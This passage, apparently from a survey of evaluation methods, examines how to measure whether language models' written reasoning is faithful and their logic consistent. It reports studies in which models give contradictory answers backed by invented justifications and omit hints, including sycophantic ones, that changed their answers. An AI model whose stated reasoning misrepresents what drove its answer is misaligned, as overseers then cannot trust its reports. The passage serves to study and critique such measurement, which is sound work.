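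The researchers first used a version of TruthfulQA in which the correct option was always A. Pythia DPO 70M was 100% accurate without reasoning and 98.2% with it. When the researchers shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to about 26%. Its answers with and without reasoning matched at least 98% of the time in both versions, so its reasoning looked extremely unfaithful in both, despite the difference in accuracy.

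To correct for letter preferences, Bentham and colleagues divided this rate by another:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled)

The model answers without reasoning for the lower part of the fraction. The formula has the following effects on a True/False question with two options in random order:

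| | Answers match with and without reasoning | Letter stays the same after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always picks "True" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the correction, a model that always picks A no longer looks less faithful than a coin toss. The correction doesn't remove the effect of a preference for the word "True", because a model with that preference picks the word wherever it appears. That model therefore gets the same faithfulness score as a model that is always right, which is the lowest score possible.

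The table also helps to explain what Bentham and colleagues found across three model families and eight benchmarks. Before the correction, accuracy was almost unrelated to unfaithfulness, with a straight-line fit accounting for only 2.5% of the variation (R² = 0.025). After the correction, the fit accounted for 74% (R² = 0.740), and more accurate models looked less faithful. An accurate model tends to give the same right answer with and without reasoning, which raises the numerator. It also tends to follow the right option when the options are reordered, which lowers the denominator.

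Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may already know what their chains of thought state and can use that knowledge without writing it down. They do not conclude that accuracy makes reasoning unfaithful, and they caution against using changes in a model's answer to measure faithfulness at all.

### Both answers cannot be Yes

Reversing a question can expose a fixed answer that the other tests miss. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", comparing places, books, films and people by properties such as location, length and date. They chose pairs in which exactly one answer should be Yes, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions must be wrong once.

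One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, the stated reason was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

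The main experiment had 4,834 pairs and ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as those about which book is longer, leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
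- The question it got wrong more often was one where the right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 3.25% | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% |
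| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

A model that always answered Yes would score 100%, even if it admitted its habit, because the three conditions depend only on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call their measure *behavioural* faithfulness and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a true account of the model's internal process. They also read a sample of 227 flagged pairs and found that the vast majority looked unfaithful.

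The models justified their contradictory answers mainly by changing the facts or changing the argument. In the eight models with the most flagged pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved only changed facts, such as a different release date for the same film. Another 18% involved only a changed argument, as with the salt flat.

When the facts change between paired questions, the reasoning might still be faithful, because rewording a question could lead a model to recall different information, which then determines its answer. That doesn't explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same. There is also some evidence that the lean exists before the reasoning starts. Using Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it processed the prompt, the researchers could predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often it answered Yes to different types of question. They say they have not established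 which causes which.

Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the lowest rates. One of the researchers judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous, and nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%. An ambiguous pair counts only if the model also favours one answer consistently, so ambiguity could explain some of these results but need not. It is much less likely to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%.

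Declining to answer can also make a model look more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithfulness rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when it had a larger thinking budget. With the smaller budget, it failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger one. On some of the questions it had declined to answer with the smaller budget, it invented reasons for Yes or No with the larger one. Explicitly allowing "N/A" as an answer did not solve the problem. It lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's only to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate without extended thinking rose slightly.

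These questions test factual knowledge, and benchmarks of negated questions apply the same idea to logical inference.

### What a hint test can miss

Critics of hint tests argue that a chain of thought can be largely faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model first answers False about Fae, then sees a note that a logician would answer True. It checks the premises again, finds its mistake, writes a correct proof and answers True. If the proof doesn't mention the logician, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, even though the proof may have determined the answer.

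Some results support this criticism. Young describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model may leave out a helpful hint because it can confirm the hint itself. Young also cites the argument that a chain of thought can help detect unsafe behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's internal process.

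Defenders can reply that the hint still changed the answer from False to True, and that someone who read only the proof wouldn't know the logician's opinion had influenced it. This reply is most convincing when the hint is wrong, because no sound proof can then explain the switch. A low score therefore shows that a model often leaves this kind of influence out of its written reasoning, but not that the rest of the reasoning is false.

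Hint tests still find large differences between recent models. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, several from late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. Earlier tests had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The type of hint also mattered, and the models acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that appealed to sycophancy.

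However, the scores include only responses in which a hint influenced the answer. Young's 41,832 runs correspond to one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted runs. The more strongly a model prefers one label, the less often it switches answers, so fewer of its responses can be scored. A model that always gives the same answer has no responses to score.

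How open a model appears to be about using a hint also depends on who judges its responses and which text they read. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For sycophancy hints, Cohen's kappa between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, which is barely better than chance agreement. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the models' thinking acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final text for the user.

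Early answering has been less convincing on newer models. Mehta ran that test on 100 school maths problems, with one chain per problem. Reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek was 98% accurate with reasoning, so by the limit above, it can have answered at most 58% of the problems correctly without it. Its 44% therefore mainly reflects how often it needed written reasoning to solve a problem.

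When Mehta sampled five chains per problem, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. This is hard to believe, because the model writes each chain the same way regardless of how many are sampled, and the test scores each one separately. The average should have stayed about the same, as it did for GPT-5.2. Claude's accuracy in that run was 74.3%, which is impossible on 100 problems, so some results were probably missing.

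Researchers also can't run every test on every model. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not publish their chains of thought. Han and colleagues excluded closed models from their main comparison because the providers make it difficult to edit a model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the contrary argument in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as the user's opinion.

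### Faithful reasoning and correct answers

A model can have both accurate answers and faithful written reasoning, but neither guarantees the other. A model can faithfully describe the mistaken argument that led it to a wrong answer, or give a right answer by default and then write a proof it didn't use to reach it.

Han and colleagues tested the relationship between accuracy and faithfulness with 7,186 items from seven kinds of task, including logic problems from ProntoQA. Across 12 open-weight models, about half of the scored outputs met their three conditions for faithfulness. After removing average differences between models and between tasks, they found a correlation of 0.090 between the two (95% confidence interval −0.141 to 0.312), so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a moderate positive one.

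The study's faithfulness scores on logic varied widely between models. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 88.6% of the scored items and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 8.6%. The gpt-oss models often dropped the planted argument without explaining why. The missing explanation makes their reasoning harder to follow, but ignoring a bad argument is not a logical error.

Training may be one reason faithfulness and accuracy diverge. Han and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and the right format. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Such rewards do not directly reinforce consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer.

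Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, instead had two experts judge individual chains of thought from four models answering questions on logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions.

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 48% |

Nearly a quarter of the correct answers had unfaithful reasoning, and nearly half of the wrong ones had faithful reasoning. Accuracy and faithfulness were still related here, since faithful reasoning was 29 percentage points more common among correct answers than wrong ones. This doesn't contradict *RFEval*, which defined faithfulness differently and controlled for differences between models and tasks, whereas these totals combine models and tasks.

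The experts' method may also have created part of the link between faithfulness and accuracy. They couldn't observe what produced an answer, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. The always-True model's valid proof that Fae is not herbivorous would probably pass this check, and its argument about cats eating grass would probably fail. The model would then seem faithful when it was right and unfaithful when it was wrong, although it would have answered True either way. The experts' close agreement with each other shows only that they applied the same criteria.

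Shen and colleagues used these judgements to check automatic tests of faithfulness. One test, early answering, detected unfaithful chains with F1 scores of 10.7% to 63.2%, depending on the model and the subject. It averaged about 41%, against 32% for random guessing. Calling every chain unfaithful would score about 49% on the combined set, though the share of unfaithful chains varies between subjects. Language models that judged the whole chain did better, scoring 41.6% to 79.2%, perhaps partly because they read the same text as the experts.

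### Refusing every question

A constant response can also score well on source faithfulness, which is whether a response says only what the supplied text supports. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) defines a faithfulness score of 100% as no fabrications, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 100%.

Their experiment shows a real model moving in that direction. They hid invented facts in long passages of Balzac's fiction and asked models 30 questions about them. Some questions required finding a stated fact, and others required drawing an inference. One prompt asked only for the most logical answer, and a stricter one also told the model to say when the text did not contain the answer.

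| ChatGPT-5-mini | Source faithfulness | Stated facts found | Correct inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text lengths, standard prompt | 74.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| All text lengths, strict prompt | 89.8% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Longest text, standard prompt | 73% | 89% | 88% |
| Longest text, strict prompt | 90% | 72% | 68% |

With the longest text, the strict prompt raised source faithfulness by 17 points but lowered correct inferences by 20. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the losses to refusals on questions whose answers were in the text. The same prompt raised DeepSeek-v3.2's source faithfulness from 86.7% to 91.2% across all lengths, while the share of stated facts it found fell by less than a point, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A cautious model and one that refuses everything can both have high source faithfulness, so telling them apart requires checking their results on answerable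 questions.

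## Testing with negated, reversed and reworded questions

Arcuschin and colleagues exposed fixed answers by reversing comparisons between two places or two films. Logic benchmarks can expose them by negating questions. Like the studies of label bias, these tests use only the model's answers, so they do not measure faithfulness in any of its four senses.

### One point for two right answers

In the example about Fae the cat, a researcher can ask whether it follows that Fae is not herbivorous, and then whether it *fails* to follow. The right answers are Yes and No. Under *paired scoring*, the model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. A model that always answers Yes gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets half the questions right on average, and gets ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs right.

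The rule extends to larger groups. *HallusionBench* (2023), a test for models that take images as input, includes a score that gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every image in a group. Larger groups are harder to pass by guessing, because a model that answers by coin toss gets all *k* yes/no questions in a group right with probability 1/2ᵏ.

If a model gets a share *a* of the plain questions right and a share *b* of the negated ones, its paired score must lie within these limits:

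a + b − 1 ≤ paired score ≤ the smaller of a and b

A model that correctly answers 90% of the plain questions and 60% of the negated ones gets both questions right in 50% to 60% of the pairs.

Paired scoring does not detect every kind of bias. Suppose a model accepts every conclusion but handles negation correctly, so it always answers Yes to "Does it follow?" and No to "Does it fail to follow?". Both answers are right when the conclusion follows and wrong when it does not. If 70% of the conclusions in a test follow, the model's paired score is 70%, even though it ignores the premises. A paired test therefore needs to include conclusions that do not follow and score them separately from those that do.

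### A benchmark of "probably", "might" and "must"

Hasan and colleagues combined both contrasts in 14,320 prompts about simple statements of probability. The prompts come from 15 templates for 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. In a valid one, Savir must be at a party, so he is probably there. In an invalid one, he *might* be there, which does not make it probable. The benchmark asks each question in plain and negated forms, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?":

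| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid inference** | Yes | No |
| **Invalid inference** | No | Yes |

Yes is the right answer in two of the four cells, and so is No. Hasan and colleagues average the accuracies of each pair of cells:

Acc(Yes) = ½ (valid plain + invalid negated)

Acc(No) = ½ (valid negated + invalid plain)

bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)

competence floor = the smaller of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No)

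The table shows three of the 29 models they tested.

| | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Accuracy | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 54.8% | +0.84 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.445 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.544 | 46.3% | +0.03 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 81.8% | −0.20 | 0.675 |

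Qwen3 0.6B was nearly a constant responder, right almost every time Yes was correct and wrong almost every time No was. Its accuracy was still 8.5 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, which had almost no bias but was close to chance in every cell. Ranking the models by their floors reverses their order. Hasan and colleagues counted unclear answers as wrong, which lowered Llama's floor somewhat because 14.3% of its answers were unclear.

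The floor equals the average of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) minus half the size of the bias. Hasan and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between floor and bias (r = −0.82), but the formula makes such a correlation likely.

A model that ignores the questions and answers Yes a share *q* of the time has an Acc(Yes) of *q* and an Acc(No) of 1 − *q*. One of the two must be 0.5 or less, so a floor clearly above 0.5 shows that the model uses the question in some way. Nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5:

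- Gemma 4 31B (0.675) and 12B (0.614)
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Opus 4.7 (0.570)
- Qwen3 32B (0.594)
- Gemma 3 27B (0.591) and 12B (0.518)
- OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (0.586) and 120B (0.526)

The floor combines skill and bias, so a floor below 0.5 doesn't show that a model ignores the question. GPT-5.4-mini had a floor of 0.455 but an Acc(No) of 0.80, so its average was 0.63, better than chance.

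### How much of the result comes from the questions

Hasan and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, set the gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read only the first word of each open-weight model's answer. The results therefore don't show whether the same biases would appear if the models wrote out their reasoning first.

One of the negated questions, "Does it not follow that...?", is also ambiguous, because it can sound like a request for agreement. Someone who takes it that way answers Yes when the conclusion follows, which the benchmark counts as wrong. A perfect reasoner who always read it that way would score 0%. Across all models, accuracy was 29.2% with this wording and between 48.8% and 58.4% with the other four negated wordings.

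The models with the highest floors lost the most on "Does it not follow". Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower with it than with the other negated wordings. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" with "not correct" or "not valid" in the same questions, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of Yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered Yes to 98.3% of the questions in both versions, and its accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the stronger models took the questions with "not" as requests for agreement. "Does it not follow" makes up a fifth of the negated questions, so a model that reads it this way can lose up to 0.10 from its floor.

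For invalid inferences, the benchmark counts Yes as the right answer to "Is it false that...?", even when the premise leaves the conclusion open. For example, if Savir might be at the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will be, but it doesn't follow that this is false either. A careful reader could therefore answer No to both the "true" and the "false" version of the question. Similarly, neither "Bob is kind" nor "Bob is not kind" follows from the RuleTaker premises.

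All nine models with a floor above 0.5 scored below 50% on negated questions about invalid inferences, and for seven of them these questions belong to the half that sets the floor. Gemma 4 31B's results fit the explanation especially well. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on questions about whether it was "valid" or "invalid" to conclude something, a wording that avoids the problem. It was 85% to 88% with "true" or "false", "correct" or "incorrect", and direct questions. Negated questions about invalid inferences make up about 13% of each set, so a model that missed only those would score about 87%. But the gpt-oss models did worse with "valid" and "invalid" than with "true" and "false", so the labels cannot explain every low score.

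Leaving out the negated questions removes both problems. The floor is then the accuracy on plain questions about valid inferences or the accuracy on plain questions about invalid ones, whichever is lower.

| | Floor, all questions | Floor, plain questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.586 | 0.815 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
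| Gemma 3 12B | 0.518 | 0.449 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Hasan and colleagues report that ten of the 29 models exceed 0.5 on this version and that the two floors correlate at 0.90. They conclude that the bias does not depend on negation. That holds for the weaker models, since the other 19 still do no better than 0.5. But Hasan and colleagues also write that even the successful models pass only modestly, and this does depend on the negated questions, since Opus 4.7 rises from barely passing to 0.87 on this version.

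The negated questions are still useful because plain questions alone cannot distinguish a model that always answers "Yes" from one that accepts every inference. Both have a floor of 0 on plain questions. On the full benchmark, the first has a floor of 0 and a bias of +1, while the second, if it negates correctly, has a floor of 0.5 and a bias of 0.

### Changes that should not matter

The benchmark also includes rewordings that should not change the answer. Across different activities, such as a party or a meeting, a model's accuracy differed by an average of 3.4 points between its best and worst activities. Names also had little effect on most models. For 23 of the 29, using names from any of seven nationality groups instead of the letters X and Y changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points.

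One rewording had a much larger effect. If two things are each probable, it does not follow that both will probably happen, because two events with a 60% chance each may both happen only 36% of the time. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time when the premises were about two people at one event, but only 4% of the time when they were about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. The same rewording lowered Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate from 96.5% to 56.5%.

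Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically the same, and they do have the same form. But if Savir's presentation is at the event, he must attend to give it. Attending *and* presenting is then exactly as probable as presenting, so the conclusion is correct. Models that accepted it may have used this background knowledge instead of the argument's form. In a rewording test, a sensible assumption can therefore look like a failure of logic if the new words change what a reader would assume.

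### Consistency rules that a constant answer satisfies

Other tests check whether a model's answers obey logical rules, so they don't need a gold label for every statement. A model that answers "True" to everything always satisfies some of these rules and always breaks others.

An *implication* rule has the form "if A, then B". A model breaks it by accepting A and rejecting B. The *conditional-violation* score counts how often this happens among the rules whose first part the model accepts:

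conditional violation = (rules where the model accepts A and rejects B) / (rules where the model accepts A)

A score of 0 is best. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, subtract the fraction from 1 and call the result logical consistency. One of their examples is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Adding the rule that if a daffodil is a bird, it has wings gives a small test:

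| Statement | Right answer | Always-True model | Model with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daffodil is a flower | True | True | True |
| A daffodil is mortal | True | True | False |
| A daffodil is a bird | False | True | False |
| A daffodil has wings | False | True | False |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 75% |
| **Conditional violation** | | 0 of 2 = 0% | 1 of 1 = 100% |

The always-True model answers True to both parts of both rules, so it never breaks either rule. The other model is more accurate but breaks the only rule that applies to its answers. An always-False model never answers True to the first part of a rule, so no rule applies and its score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

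*Negation consistency* requires a model to answer "True" to exactly one of a statement and its negation. A model that always answers "True" fails every pair, as does one that always answers "False". The first, for example, accepts both "A daffodil is a flower" and "A daffodil is not a flower". The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

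When a model is asked what follows from a set of premises, it can be right to reject both a statement and its negation, as with Bob's kindness in RuleTaker. Accepting both is always wrong if the premises are consistent.

The same contrast appears in research on models' knowledge of everyday objects. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked GPT-3 and Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, whether one part of an object is above, inside or next to another. GPT-3 answered True to 13% of the statements and Macaw to 58%. The table shows how often the models broke four kinds of rule.

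| Rule | Always-True model | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: if X is next to Y, Y is next to X | 0% | 66% | 30% |
| Inverse: if X is above Y, Y is below X | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Transitivity: if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z | 0% | 32% | 10% |
| Asymmetry: X and Y cannot each be above the other | 100% | 23% | 65% |

Macaw, which answered True more often than GPT-3, did better on the three rules that an always-True model satisfies and worse on the asymmetry rule, which such a model breaks. The number of True answers alone explains some of this difference. A model that answered True at random 58% of the time, as often as Macaw did, would break the first three rules about 42% of the time and the asymmetry rule about 58% of the time. At GPT-3's rate of 13%, the figures would be 87% and 13%.

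Both models did better than these random baselines on the first three rules but worse on asymmetry, possibly because they were not sensitive enough to word order. A model that gives the same answer to "the yolk surrounds the shell" and "the shell surrounds the yolk" will satisfy symmetry but break asymmetry.

Averaging over all the rules that applied obscures these differences. GPT-3's overall violation rate was 43% and Macaw's was 19%, which makes Macaw look more than twice as consistent. But transitivity accounted for about three-quarters of the rules that applied to Macaw's answers, and answering True often makes that rule easier to satisfy. Macaw's accuracy was 59.5%, and always answering True would have scored 58.8%.

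A model that mostly answers False can also look fairly consistent. Calanzone and colleagues trained a smaller version of Macaw on a set of statements that were about 90% false, and it learned to label almost any statement false. Its F1 on new statements was 0.03, yet its logical consistency was 72%.

Some consistency tests require the model itself to find contradictions, and its answers can again show label bias. In *LogiConBench*, a model gets several statements, each marked True or False, and must decide whether the marks contradict one another. With five statements and no examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right on 95.1% of the consistent lists and 2.4% of the contradictory ones. Its overall accuracy was 48.75%, close to chance. With two statements, it was right on 40.5% and 44.6%, so it did not favor "consistent" on the shorter lists. GPT-5 leaned the other way on five statements,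 with 78.4% right on consistent lists and 96.6% on contradictory ones, but it was much more accurate overall. It had already passed 95% on older consistency benchmarks, so those benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### Families of reworded questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, extended paired scoring to groups of five. Their benchmark has 350 "families", each with one base question and four rewordings. In one family, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining:

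| Version | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Asks whether the ground is wet | Yes |
| Contrapositive | Restates the rule as "no wet ground, no rain" | Yes |
| Double negation | Asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet | Yes |
| Negation flip | Asks whether the ground is not wet | No |
| Passive voice | Asks whether the ground is made wet | Yes |

A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. Gu and Chen call the share of families it passes "family consistency", but the score also requires correctness. A model whose five answers all wrongly implied that the ground was dry would be consistent but still fail.

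| | Base questions right | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some of the gap between the columns exists because getting five questions right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-5.4 had been 98.9% accurate on every version, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of the families. It passed 86.6%, so the rewordings were harder for it than the base questions. But independent errors on only about 3% of the questions would produce the same score, so it does not mean that GPT-5.4 contradicts itself most of the time.

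The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of logic. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed every family on multi-step inference but only 50% of those on nested negation, which included a question about whether cats are mammals that used three negations. With high reasoning, it passed 94% of the nested-negation families. With only 50 families of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the 50% figure is about 14 points. People may also find three negations in one sentence hard, but Gu and Chen did not test people on the same questions.

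High reasoning also lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, which cancelled the gains elsewhere. The model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions, so extended reasoning had replaced one kind of error with a strong bias toward a different answer.

The third answer, "Cannot be determined", also weakens the scoring rule. When it is the right answer to a base question, it is also the right answer to the negated question, so a model that always gave it would pass every such family. Negating a question exposes a model that always gives the same answer only if the negation changes the right answer.

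### Models that notice the negation and still fail

A model that fails a pair has not necessarily ignored the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in a negation. The models favoured the right word over the wrong one on 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Mistakes included completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

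In 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's raw scores towards the word that was right for the negated sentence, though often not far enough to change its choice. Llama-3.1 was right on 95.2% of the plain sentences and 50.5% of the negated ones, so its paired score must lie between 45.7% and 50.5%. Its preference moved in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs. Even a tiny shift counts, so this figure shows that the model detected the negation but not how well it understood it.

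Newer models have similar trouble when they have to produce their own answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Of the questions each model first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer to the negated version only 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60%. The rest of the time, they repeated their original answer, which was now wrong.

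Across six open-weight models, Yoon and colleagues found that a model was more likely to repeat its first answer to the negated question when it was more confident in that answer. A logical reasoner would do the opposite, since knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain makes it easier to rule out. But people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so some of the repeated answers may reflect a guess that the "not" was a mistake.

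### McNemar's test and token bias

A change in accuracy after rewording may be due to chance. McNemar's test checks this for matched pairs. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used it to look for *token bias*, their term for a predictable change in a model's answers when a question is reworded without changing its logic.

Jiang and colleagues used the Linda problem from psychology in one experiment. Linda is outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. They gave models this problem as a worked example, followed by a new problem of the same kind. They then changed Linda's name to "Bob" in the worked example and gave the models the new problem again.

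Each problem falls into one of four cells. These counts are invented:

| | Right with "Bob" | Wrong with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with "Linda"** | 300 | 40 |
| **Wrong with "Linda"** | 15 | 145 |

Accuracy falls from 68% to 63%. The test ignores the 445 problems where the result stayed the same and compares the 40 that went from right to wrong with the 15 that went from wrong to right. If the name makes no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common:

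z = (15 − 40) / √(15 + 40) = −3.37

A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. When the total number of changes is ten or fewer, researchers use exact probabilities instead of this formula.

The models tested were from early 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All of them did worse when "Bob" replaced "Linda". Most also did worse on syllogisms when other words replaced "all" and "some", and replacing a celebrity's name with an ordinary one improved their answers. Adding the names of respected news organisations and universities to an argument had a significant effect in about half of the tests.

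Jiang and colleagues take a statistically significant result as evidence against genuine reasoning. Such a result shows that wording affects a model's answers, but a model can reason and still be somewhat sensitive to wording. With enough problems, even a very small effect becomes significant. In one of their tests, they also count improvement from hints as evidence against reasoning, though hints help human reasoners too.

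A non-significant result is even weaker evidence that a model reasons. A constant responder never changes its answer, so the counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes are both 0 and the test detects no token bias. A very unstable model can also pass. If 75 problems go from right to wrong and 75 go from wrong to right, *z* is 0, even though the name affected the result on 150 problems. McNemar's test detects a net shift in one direction, so it should be reported with accuracy and the total number of changes.

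### Consistently wrong

Answers can be perfectly consistent and still include many errors. Gu and colleagues used a solver to change models' answers about everyday objects until they broke none of the four rules, while staying as close as possible to the models' original confidence. Accuracy rose from 54% to 70% for GPT-3 and from 59% to 79% for Macaw, so 30% of GPT-3's revised answers and 21% of Macaw's were still wrong.

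Paired scoring avoids this problem by requiring both answers to be right, but it can give very different models the same score. A model that always answers Yes scores 0, and so does one that reasons perfectly but takes every question to mean its opposite. Simpler wording could fix the second model's results but not the first's. Reports should therefore include, with the paired score, the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer twice, which is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

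A model can also pass negated pairs without using the premises. In the *JustLogic* problem about relics and dogs, the conclusion is that fertilizers contain phosphorus. A model that learned this fact in training can label the conclusion true and its negation false. The nested-negation question about cats and mammals has no premises. To test inference, a researcher has to change the premises but keep the question the same, for example by deleting the statement that Fae is a cat.

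## Separating the ability to discriminate from the readiness to say True

A model may give wrong answers because it cannot tell True items from False ones, or because it answers True too readily even though it can tell them apart fairly well. Paired questions catch both failures but do not measure them separately. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures each one. Its basic measures use only a model's answers, so they do not show whether its reasoning is faithful in any of the four senses.

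### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every item gives the model some evidence for True, and that the model answers True when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence varies from item to item but is higher on average for True items. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average for True items and the average for False items, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

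Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of True items that the model calls True, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of False items that it calls True:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A model with 98% hits and 50% false alarms has almost the same d′, but its c is about −1, so it answers True on weaker evidence than the first model does.

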